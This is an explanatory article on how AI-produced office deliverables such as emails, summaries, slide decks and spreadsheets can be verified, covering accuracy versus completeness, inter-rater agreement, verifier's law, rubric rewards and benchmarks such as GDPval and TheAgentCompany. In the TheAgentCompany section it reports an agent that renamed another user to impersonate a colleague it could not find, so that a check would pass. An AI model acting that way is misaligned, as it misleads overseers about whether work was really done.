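# Which office tasks are easy to verify and which resist it

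## What it means to verify a piece of office work

Verifying a piece of office work means establishing whether a finished item (a deliverable), such as a summary, email, slide deck or spreadsheet, is correct and fit for its purpose. Managers have always done this when they read a junior's draft, as have accountants when they trace a total back to the invoices. It matters more now because AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, produce deliverables quickly and in bulk, but of high but uneven quality. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, gave agents folders of drawings, charts and contracts and asked mostly for finished files such as reports, decks and workbooks. The best-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 73.3% of the experts' criteria, weighted by importance. A file doesn't show which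 criteria it fails, so whoever receives it still has to find out.

Engineers often distinguish verification from validation. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines verification as confirming by objective evidence that a piece of work meets its specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Software teams can keep these apart because somebody writes a specification. People who ask a colleague for a memo rarely write one, so anyone checking the memo has to do both at once, and the everyday word "verification" covers both.

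### Three questions about one email

Suppose an agent reads a thread with a furniture supplier and drafts this message for an office manager to send to the finance director:

> Hi Dana, Northfield can deliver 40 desks on 14 March at $230 each, $9,200 in total. Could you approve the order by Friday? Thanks, Sam

A checker can test the work's **accuracy** by looking up whether each statement matches its source. For example, the checker can find the quantity, date and unit price in the supplier's quotation, then multiply to confirm the total. This takes a minute, and two people who do it will get the same result.

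**Completeness**, meaning that nothing important is missing, is harder to check. Suppose the quotation also limits the price to orders placed by Wednesday, and the email leaves this out. Every statement in the email is still true, but the firm will lose the price if approval comes on Friday. Rereading the email won't reveal the omission. The checker has to read the thread and know enough about purchasing to see that the expiry date matters and the supplier's new phone number does not.

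Another property to verify is **fitness for purpose**, which here means that the email gets Sam an approved order in time without making the director, Dana, feel pestered. A colleague who knows Dana can guess how Dana will react to the email, but the guess can only be checked against the reply. Even the reply is poor evidence, because Dana may approve the order despite a bad email or refuse it for unrelated reasons.

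Auditors have long distinguished accuracy from completeness. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US audit regulator's standard on audit evidence, lists "existence or occurrence" (the recorded transactions happened) and "completeness" (everything that belongs in the accounts is there) as separate claims by a company's management. The New Zealand standard, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 500* (2011), explains why they need different tests. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can test the recorded debts. Those records won't show debts that were left out, so an auditor who suspects understatement needs to check unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, later payments and delivery records with no matching entry.

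Fitness for purpose gets less attention, partly because it is awkward to score. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations, experts compared AI deliverables with a human professional's. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines one of those tasks, which was to build a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. The paper distinguishes the visible content of a piece of work from the object that other people must then review, file or build on. Graders compared the AI's tool with a human expert's version, but nobody used it in a grant review, an approval or an audit. The score therefore supports the claim that a model can produce such a tool on request, but it doesn't show whether a grants office could work with it.

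### Commission, omission and ground truth

An error of commission is something wrong in the work, such as a false figure, while an error of omission is something missing that should be there. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies this distinction to court filings that lawyers draft with AI. A fabricated citation is an error of commission, which a lawyer can check in a legal database. If the draft omits a controlling precedent, Williams argues that the only way to find the error is to redo the work, since "nothing in the output points to what is absent."

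*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes why omissions are harder to detect than wrong inclusions. In its setup, a reviewer can name any item, and a perfect oracle answers whether it belongs to *S\**, the set of everything that should be in the work. One query exposes each wrong inclusion, because the draft names it, but the draft doesn't name the items it is missing. Two different versions of *S\** can match on everything in the draft and differ only in items the draft omits. The oracle's answers are then identical for both versions unless the reviewer happens to name one of the differing items. So a reviewer who can't go through every possible item, and who has no independent count or list of what should be there, can't certify that a draft is complete.

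This is a weaker conclusion than Williams's. Chen and colleagues point out that people may notice an omission even when nobody can rule omissions out. An experienced buyer would ask about the quotation's expiry date out of habit. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. A list of what should be present also helps. If a meeting had seven agenda items and the minutes have six headings, a reader can see that something is missing without knowing what the seventh discussion was about, though that reader could not fill the gap.

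All of this requires ground truth, an independent record or agreed answer to compare the work with. The supplier's quotation is ground truth for the price of the desks, but a memo on whether to buy desks at all may have none. Williams notes that ground truth in legal work is usually contested, because what counts as correct depends on the jurisdiction, the doctrine and the client's goals.

It is useful to know whether ground truth is merely out of reach or does not exist. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates the two with a quantity called the reliability ceiling:

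*R\** = *I(X;Y)* / *H(Y)*, and 1 − *R\** = δᵣ + δᵤ

Here *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the right output *Y*, and *I(X;Y)* is the part of that uncertainty that the input *X* removes. The shortfall has two components, δᵣ and δᵤ. More context, such as a missing file or the client's known preferences, can remove δᵣ. Nothing can remove δᵤ, because it comes from matters of taste or judgment with no fixed answer. Arithmetic has neither component. A factual question about documents the model has not seen has only δᵣ, while open-ended advice has some δᵤ.

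The scheme is coarse when applied to whole deliverables, because a memo's figures may have no δᵤ while its recommendation has a lot. The scheme also needs a rule for when differently worded outputs count as equivalent. For code, Majumdar can count two programs as the same if they pass the same tests, but nobody has a corresponding test for memos.

### How good is a check?

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Researchers usually measure it by planting known errors, because otherwise they can't tell how many there are to find. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Chen and colleagues asked language models to review lists of synonyms with two valid entries removed. A mid-sized model restored 15% of the missing words and a larger one restored 38%. But on lists with nothing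 missing, the larger model proposed 5.5 spurious additions on average, against 1.2 for the smaller, so some of its gain probably came from suggesting more words overall.

Where no ground truth exists, researchers fall back on inter-rater agreement: how often two qualified judges reach the same verdict on the same work. Raw percentages can flatter here, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns. Suppose two reviewers each pass 95 memos out of 100 and reject five, but a different five. They agree on 90 memos. Two reviewers who passed 95% at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

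κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It comes to about −0.05, slightly worse than chance, and rightly so: the two reviewers never once agreed on a bad memo.

Agreement also depends on which question the judges answer. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated answers from a chatbot that handles students' questions about university policy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.89 on whether the source documents supported an answer and 0.69 on whether the answer was correct. The sample was only about 40 answers, but the difference is consistent with the idea that looking something up leaves less room for opinion. Even high agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they can share a blind spot.

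### Asymmetry of verification

Checking a piece of work takes time and expertise, and in practice the important question is how much it takes compared with doing the work. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples across the range in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a sudoku means trying many digits against the constraints, while checking a filled grid means reading nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes for repeats. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, because the obvious way to check is to add them again. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, because a confident sentence written in seconds may take somebody else an afternoon to trace.

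*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar split when language models did the checking. Their checks helped more on sudoku than on tasks such as matrix multiplication, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

The same piece of work can be easy to check in one respect and very hard to check in another. Wei's example of a large asymmetry is a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. Its security is harder to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives security as a case where the code may be fairly easy to write but proving that it has no holes may require a full audit. Similarly, checking the price in Sam's email takes seconds, but checking whether anything is missing requires reading the whole thread.

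Preparation can make work easier to check. A marker with an answer key can grade a competition problem without being able to solve it, and a programmer with good test cases can check code without reading it. For office work, Singh and colleagues had an expert spend three to eight hours per task assembling the files, producing a model solution and writing a rubric, which averaged 71 criteria. Each criterion gives the expected value or property, so a grader can mark the deliverable without needing the input files or solving the task again. On a sample of 50 tasks, human experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of the criteria.

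Writing the key still takes work, though. At three to eight hours each, 200 tasks take 600 to 1,600 hours of expert time. That time is worth spending on a benchmark because the same key is used to grade every new model. It might also be worth spending on a monthly report. For a memo that somebody needs once, writing the key would take about as long as writing the memo.

Answer keys and tests can also be wrong, either by rejecting correct work or by accepting faulty work. Chen and colleagues found that test suites written by language models accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, because the models added requirements that nobody had set. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding problems in which 25–28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Many quick checks are lenient by design, since they test only a necessary condition. *Negative-Only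 Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls this one-sided verifiability, meaning that a failure is evidence that the work is wrong, but a pass shows only that the check found none of the faults it covers. Most checks that an office can automate are of this type. For example, checking that a spreadsheet's columns add up can reveal an arithmetic error but not the use of last year's prices.

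### What makes a task checkable

Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

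A sudoku solution is objectively right or wrong, and it can be checked in seconds, at scale and with consistent results. An office deliverable, as it normally arrives, lacks most of these properties. In GDPval, expert graders weighed structure, style and relevance along with correctness, and two experts agreed 71% of the time, so the standard was at best partly objective. Each comparison took over an hour, which is much less than the seven hours a professional needed on average to do the task but much longer than checking a sudoku. Ranking two reports is also easier than certifying that either is right. The checking is hard to scale because every comparison needs someone from the occupation concerned. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader to reduce the need for experts, and it matched the human experts 66% of the time.

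If experts disagree this often, a single verdict is a noisy measure of quality. Office work comes closest to having the property of continuous reward, because graders can rank several slide decks or score one against a rubric instead of calling it right or wrong, although a ranking is only as good as the judgments behind it. The 99.8% agreement in Singh and colleagues' study suggests that a detailed rubric can make office work much easier to verify, at least for accuracy and for omissions the rubric's author foresaw. However, that figure measures agreement on whether a deliverable meets each criterion, not on whether the criteria capture what the client needed.

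These properties matter for training because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, formal logic, games and code among the suitable domains. For code, the check is a set of tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In the minimal version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails one or runs out of time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a small training run with 10,239 Python problems and eight attempts at each. The procedure compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43,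 so each passing program gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes programs like the two that passed more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. No person reads any of the programs, so the method can run through tens of thousands of attempts. This is also why Wei's "verifier's law" predicts that AI will be easiest to train on the tasks that are easiest to check.

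## How summaries, emails, slide decks and other office tasks can be checked

Hardly any office deliverables arrive with a test suite, but nearly all of them contain something a program could check. Eight common tasks compare as follows, assuming that the checker has the source files:

| Task | Ground truth | What a program could test | What needs an expert | What only time reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
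| Bank reconciliation | Bank statement and the firm's own cash ledger | Entries match by date and amount; the balances agree after the listed differences | Whether an odd difference is a delay, a mistake or fraud | Whether outstanding checks clear |
| Invoice data entry | The invoice, purchase order and delivery record | Fields match the order; totals add up; no duplicate invoice numbers | Which account an unusual charge belongs to | Whether the supplier disputes the payment |
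| Spreadsheet forecast | Past results, for the inputs only | Formulas, totals and links to the source data | Whether the assumptions are reasonable | Actual sales or costs |
| Contract clause extraction | The contract | Each quoted clause appears on the cited page | Whether oddly worded text has the same effect as the clause sought | How a court reads it in a dispute |
| Meeting summary | A recording or transcript, if one exists | Names, dates and figures; every agenda item appears | Which remarks were decisions, and which ones mattered | Whether people do what the summary lists |
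| Customer email | Order records and company policy | Order number, refund amount, delivery date | Tone; whether the reply addresses the real complaint | Whether the customer stays |
| Slide deck | Source data, for the figures only | Figures match the source; text fits on the slide | Whether the argument holds and suits the audience | Whether the proposal works |
| Strategy memo | Records, for the factual background only | Sums, citations, required sections | Whether the memo treats risks and alternatives fairly | Whether the strategy works, though even this is weak evidence |

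A program can check only part of even the most mechanical of these tasks. In a bank reconciliation, a bookkeeper explains why the firm's cash records differ from the bank's. Suppose the bank statement shows $52,400 and the ledger shows $50,900. The bookkeeper lists a $1,500 check that the firm has written but the supplier hasn't yet cashed. A program can confirm that 52,400 − 1,500 = 50,900 and that the check is in the ledger, but not that the supplier did any work for the money. It also won't detect a payment recorded under the wrong supplier's name, because that error doesn't change the total.

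Clause extraction is just as mechanical to check when the agent finds a clause, because the checker can search the contract for the quoted words. Entries that read "none found" are harder to check. If the agent reports that a lease has no clause letting the landlord end it early, the checker has no quoted words to search for. Somebody has to read the lease, because the landlord's right may be in a paragraph headed "Redevelopment".

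A meeting transcript shows what people said but not always what they decided. If a manager said "let's go with Northfield unless the price changes", one note-taker might record a decision and another an open question. The attendees can settle which it was if they remember the discussion the same way.

A reviewer can check the arithmetic in an annual forecast the day it arrives, but has to wait until the year is over to check the prediction. Even then, one result is weak evidence about the forecaster's method. If a firm predicts sales of $2 million and sells $1.7 million, the forecaster may have been careless, or a large customer may have gone bankrupt. Twenty forecasts that all came out too high would be much better evidence of a bad method. Strategy memos rarely build up such a record, because a firm writes few of them and each concerns a different decision. The firm also never sees what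 would have happened under the option it turned down.

### Checking a slide deck

Separating the parts of each task that are easy to check from those that are hard to check is more useful than ranking the tasks in the table from reconciliations to strategy memos. Suppose a slide reads "Sales rose 12% after the March price cut, so we should cut prices in every region." The checker can open the accounts, find sales of $5.0 million before the cut and $5.6 million after it, and confirm the 12%. The accounts won't show whether the price cut caused the rise. An analyst could partly test this by asking what else changed in March and whether sales also rose in regions that kept their old prices. Whether to cut prices everywhere depends on margins, competitors' likely reactions and how much risk the firm wants to take, and two competent executives could disagree about it after reading the same evidence.

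A deck can pass every numerical check and still recommend the wrong thing. A numerical error can also have little effect on the recommendation. If the true rise was 11%, the slide contains an error, but the case for cutting prices is about as good as before.

Software can check a slide deck's layout quite well. In one of the GDPval experiments, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn every page or slide into an image before submitting its files, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and run a program to detect blank pages. The share of agents that inspected their own files this way rose from 15% to 97%. Stray black squares, which had appeared in over half of the model's PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

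Yet experts preferred the model's work only five percentage points more often than before. That may be partly because 64% of the decks were still broken, and partly because the experts also cared about content. Among the models in the study, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, so a good-looking deck is little evidence that its figures are right.

### Checking a two-page summary of a 40-page report

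A checker can compare a summary with its complete source, so summaries should be among the easier deliverables to check. The difficulty depends on which errors the checker is looking for.

At 500 words a page, a two-page summary of a 40-page report has 1,000 words, or 50 sentences if they average 20 words. If ten of those only introduce or connect, and the other 40 average one and a half factual statements each, the checker has 60 statements to look up. ("The pilot ran for six months and cost $80,000" makes two.) With page references, each lookup might take a minute and the whole check an hour. Without them, the checker first has to find each passage in the report's 20,000 words, so asking an agent for page references is a simple way to make its work easier to check.

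A few statements can't be checked with a single lookup. Checking "Most sites reported delays" requires counting sites across the report, and checking "the report gives no estimate of maintenance costs" requires searching all of it.

The checker could save time by testing only some of the statements. Suppose three of the 60 are wrong and the checker picks 20 at random. The chance of missing all three errors is

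(40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.29

That trade-off is reasonable for finding out whether a summary is generally careless, but poor when a single wrong figure could do serious damage.

Suppose a paragraph on page 31 mentions that the pilot's main supplier has gone out of business, and the summary leaves this out. If the report's paragraphs average 100 words, it has 200 of them. The 60 lookups cover at most 60 paragraphs, all of which the summary already draws on. Reading a random half of the other 140 would give the checker a 50% chance of finding the one about the supplier. The checker could rule out such an omission only by reading all 140, which would mean reading the whole report.

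Reading the source at 240 words a minute takes about 83 minutes, which isn't much longer than the lookups. But the number of lookups depends on the length of the summary, while the search for omissions depends on the length of the source. With a 400-page report and the same two-page summary, the lookups would still take an hour, but the reading would take about 14 hours.

Even after reading the whole report, the checker has to judge which omissions matter. The summary is a twentieth as long as the report, so it leaves out most of the detail on purpose, and only a few of the omissions are important. Which ones are important depends on the reader. A finance director would want to know about the supplier, while a head of personnel might care more about a line on staffing.

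A checker can look for omissions in a summary without reading the whole report. They can search the report for words such as "risk" and "however", or compare the summary with a list of what it should cover, such as the report's table of contents or ten questions that the finance director writes down beforehand. But the questions may leave out something important that few people would think to ask, such as whether a supplier still exists.

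### Grading by experts: GDPval

OpenAI paid experts to read all the work produced for GDPval, its benchmark of office tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and had them turn their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and a public subset has 220.

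For the public subset, other experts from the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The graders weren't supposed to know which deliverable came from a model, but they could sometimes have guessed because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

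The experts' 71% agreement rate is not quite the share of identical verdicts. A verdict *H* counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

*A* = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

averaged over all pairs of graders. If one prefers the model's version and the other calls it a tie, they count as half in agreement. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would score 50%.

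This figure is compatible with very different views of whether office work has right answers. Leave ties aside, and imagine that every comparison has a correct verdict, which each expert reaches independently with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71

which gives *p* ≈ 0.82. Each expert would be right 82% of the time, and the majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. Now imagine instead that in 42% of comparisons one deliverable is so clearly better that everybody picks it, while in the other 58% the profession is evenly split on a matter of taste. Agreement is then 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5, which is also 0.71. But here, extra graders wouldn't help with the 58%, because there is no right verdict to find. The truth is probably a mixture, and the 71% alone can't show in what proportions.

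The experts were choosing between two deliverables that might both be good enough to use. Their disagreement shows that one expert's preference is weak evidence, but not that the work was faulty or that experts would disagree about whether a column adds up. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts to rate the losing deliverables. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the expert preferred the model's version. Nearly half of the ratings were that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

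Agreement also varied by model and was highest for the weaker ones, whose deliverables were easier to distinguish from a professional's. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so graders had little reason to disagree. As models get closer to professional quality, experts will probably agree less often on which version is better, even if their judgment is no worse.

The automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, about three quarters of the way from chance (50%) to the rate at which the experts agreed with one another. The grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less on work from OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for example when a task needed internet access.

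A benchmark can use unreliable verdicts because it collects so many. With 220 tasks and nine comparisons on each, a model's score is based on nearly 2,000 verdicts, and much of the noise averages out. When an office manager has one reviewer check one memo, there are no other verdicts to average out that reviewer's errors.

GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge, which are some of the hardest to check. Graders judged 89% of the requests in the public subset to be well specified. In a separate test, GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data or how to format the result.

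### Grading by program: TheAgentCompany

Office tasks are much easier to check when a program can grade the output. Each question in OfficeQA Pro, one of the benchmarks that Hua and colleagues examine, has a single answer. One question requires the model to find figures for US defense spending in 1940 and 1953 in a collection of Treasury bulletins, adjust them for inflation and round the result. A program then compares the number with the answer key. Nobody has to read an analyst's report, so the score doesn't show whether the model could write one that a colleague could follow and check.

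Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, kept more of the job and tested pieces of it. They built an imaginary software firm with its own file store, project tracker and chat system, and with colleagues played by a language model. The agent gets one of 175 tasks, and programs then inspect what it did and the state in which it left the firm's systems. Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. An agent's score is

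*S* = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four points out of eight therefore scores 0.25, which reflects the fact that half a job is often worth much less than half of the whole.

In one finance task, the agent fills in a section of a US tax form from the firm's financial records. It gets five points if all 16 answers are correct and three more for asking the right finance director about two ambiguous questions. This scoring covers the job fairly well, because a tax form has correct answers that the benchmark's makers worked out in advance.

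The approach works less well for summaries. In another task, the agent has to analyze the firm's performance, write a summary and post it in a chat channel. It gets one point for opening the analytics page, three for collecting all the required figures, such as the number of open tasks, and one for posting the summary. No points depend on whether the summary explains how the firm is doing, so an agent that just pasted six numbers into the chat would presumably get full marks.

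Xu and colleagues had a language model grade the work against a rubric or reference answer where a fixed test wouldn't work, and 51 of the tasks use such a grader at some point. Writing and testing everything took 20 people about 3,000 hours in total, or about 17 hours per task.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in a later revision of the paper, completed 30% of the tasks. But one failure still shows how an agent can sometimes leave the traces a program checks for without doing the work. The agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. A test that looked only for a message to someone of that name would have passed.

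The need for automatic grading also affected which tasks went into the benchmark. Xu and colleagues write that their tasks are fairly straightforward for this reason, and that they left out creative work such as thinking up new products. Other benchmark makers seem to have made similar choices. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped examples from 43 agent benchmarks onto the occupations of the US labor market. Computing and mathematics dominated, although they account for only 7.6% of employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, though most work in both is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since benchmark makers favor fields where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify. If they are right, the typical benchmark score is mostly evidence about the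 "what a program could test" column of the table above, and there is much less evidence about the columns to its right.

### Grading by reversal: DELEGATE-52

Document editing can be checked without expert graders or an answer key. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had a model make a change to a document and then undo it in a fresh session. For example, the model splits a nonprofit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back together in date order. If it does both steps correctly, the result matches the original ledger, so the edits can be checked by comparing the two.

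The comparison has to ignore harmless differences. For each of 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and scores how well they match the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter where the original had 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot.

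Nineteen models each went through ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1% and GPT 5.4 with 71.5%, so these three leading models lost or altered about 25% of the content on average. The average across all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models kept it essentially intact. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

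Models often made several nearly perfect edits and then lost ten points or more in a single round trip. These large failures account for about 80% of the total loss. With GPT 5.4, 14% of runs had at least one such failure after the first round trip, and 55% did by the end. A person who checks the first few edits and finds them flawless therefore learns fairly little about the later ones.

Weaker models mostly did damage by deleting content, while the leading ones mostly kept the content but introduced errors. This affects which checks are useful, because counting the entries in a ledger will reveal missing entries but not changed amounts.

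Laban and colleagues' method only works for edits that have an exact reverse. Nobody can turn a two-page summary back into the 40-page report, and "make this email friendlier" has no unique opposite. The score also measures whether the content survived, not whether the edit was good. A model that did only half of the splitting would find the merging easier. Laban and colleagues used a language model to check a sample of over 12,000 edits for such shortcuts. It rated 94% of them as at least partly attempted, but about one in six as only partly carried out, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

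The results may also be worse than what an office would see. Microsoft Research's May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test in which people barely intervene between edits. Commercial products often add checking steps and specialized tools. Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for handling files and running code, and all four did slightly worse with them, but Microsoft Research cautions that this simple set-up doesn't represent products built for a particular kind of work.

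The newest model in the study is GPT 5.4, from March 2026. The follow-up added no newer models, and nobody appears to have published scores for later ones. OpenAI's models had improved quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4 in 16 months. Today's leading models probably corrupt less than 25% of a document over 20 edits, but how much less is unknown.

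## Two views of whether AI can learn work that is hard to score

AI systems have improved fastest at work that a program can score, such as mathematics and coding. Researchers disagree about what this means for memos, presentations and other work that no program can fully score. On the verifiability view, fast learning depends on automatic scoring, so AI will master hard-to-score tasks much later than the rest. On the rubric view, people can create scores for judgment work too, by listing what a good memo should contain and having a language model check each point.

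### The verifiability view

In July 2025, Wei published the "verifier's law", which holds that AI is easier to train on tasks that can be checked. As part of the law, Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025 in an essay called *Verifiability*. *The verifiability gradient*, a note that builds on the essay, quotes its main claim: "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify." Software 2.0 is Karpathy's term for programs that come out of training, as opposed to programs that somebody specifies line by line. Karpathy lists three properties that let a model practice a task:

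1. Resettable: the model can start over after a failed attempt.
2. Efficient: attempts are cheap enough to make a great many.
3. Rewardable: an automatic process can score each attempt.

Matching invoices to purchase orders has all three properties. Negotiating with a supplier isn't resettable, because the supplier remembers the last offer. A developer could simulate the supplier, but then the model would learn to negotiate with the simulation. A strategy memo is resettable, because the model can write another draft, but nobody can automatically score whether the strategy would have worked.

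The argument for this view is that reinforcement learning needs many attempts, because a model learns from the differences between its own attempts. The coding run described earlier made eight attempts at each of 10,239 problems, so one pass through them produced 81,912 programs to score. At a second each, one computer could score them in 23 hours and a hundred computers in 14 minutes. If an expert spent an hour scoring each one, roughly what a GDPval comparison took, the job would take about 41 working years.

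The scores also have to be accurate. Suppose that a useful habit, such as checking units before adding figures, raises the share of correct attempts from 50% to 60%. A perfect check shows the full ten-point rise. Now suppose that the check gives the right verdict only 70% of the time. Without the habit, it passes

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50%

of attempts, and with the habit it passes

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%.

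The rise has shrunk from ten points to four. The number of attempts needed to distinguish a real rise from luck is proportional to the inverse square of the rise, so a model trained against this check needs about six times as many attempts to learn the same habit, since (10/4)² is 6.25.

When a model can make many quick attempts and each is scored accurately, a developer can update the model, collect better attempts and update it again within hours. Wei considers this speed critical and thinks it explains why progress has been faster in the digital world than the physical one. A firm that waited a year to see whether each strategy worked could give a model only one round of feedback a year, and that feedback would mostly reflect luck.

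Wei's favorite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. But AlphaEvolve has to find only one good answer to a problem, so the tricks it uses don't have to work on any other. An agent that writes client memos also has to do well on the next client, whose situation it has never practiced on.

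*The verifiability gradient* points out that a model can still improve its work by retrying tasks after training. Checks help it decide when to stop. An agent can keep correcting a budget until the totals match, but it has no equivalent check for a recommendation.

Wei's historical evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But as Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes few such tasks, and it can't show how far AI lags on them.

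Neither Wei nor Karpathy rules out AI doing work that is hard to verify. Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a 2026 talk, reports that Karpathy expects AI could eventually automate everything, with verifiability mainly determining the order. Karpathy also attributes the unevenness to what developers choose to train their models on. The account's example is the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If training choices are the main reason AI lags at writing memos, the lag could shrink quickly once developers work on it.

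Experts interviewed by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also thought that verifiability mattered. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) identifies eight limitations that keep current systems from automating most cognitive work, and its summary starts with tasks that are hard to verify. AISI says such tasks are hard to train on because the consequences of a strategic decision can take a long time to appear and are difficult to trace to it, and because some decisions involve aesthetic or intuitive judgments that are hard to rate objectively. It suggests that winning an essay prize with human judges would be a sign of progress.

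AISI mostly interviewed people who expect that scaling up language models will be enough to automate most cognitive work. Their answers are more telling because even these optimists about current methods saw a barrier here. But the interviews are old for this field. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the full report behind the summary, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, describes AI systems as of September 2025. At that time, AISI wrote that humans had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could complete, half the time, checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This fits the verifiability view, although METR also reported progress on tasks that are hard to score.

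### The rubric view

People who hold the rubric view mostly accept this account of how models learn, but they disagree with it about which tasks can have a fast automatic score. A program can't judge whether a memo gives good advice, but an expert can list what good advice would include in a particular case, and a language model can check a draft for each item. Researchers call a language model that grades work this way an LLM judge.

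Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the method. Suppose a consulting firm wants to train a model to write client memos. One of the practice tasks is to advise a bakery chain on whether to renew the lease on its downtown shop, given the lease, the landlord's offer and the shop's accounts. An expert reads the files and writes six criteria, each with a weight for its importance. The model then writes several drafts, and the LLM judge decides whether each draft meets each criterion:

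| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends renewing or leaving, with a reason | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that notice must reach the landlord by June 30 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Gives the new rent as $8,400 a month | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the shop with another site | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains the tenant's right to leave early | 2 | No | Yes |
| Opens with a short summary | 1 | No | Yes |

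The reward is a weighted sum, divided by the total weight so that it falls between 0 and 1:

*R* = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

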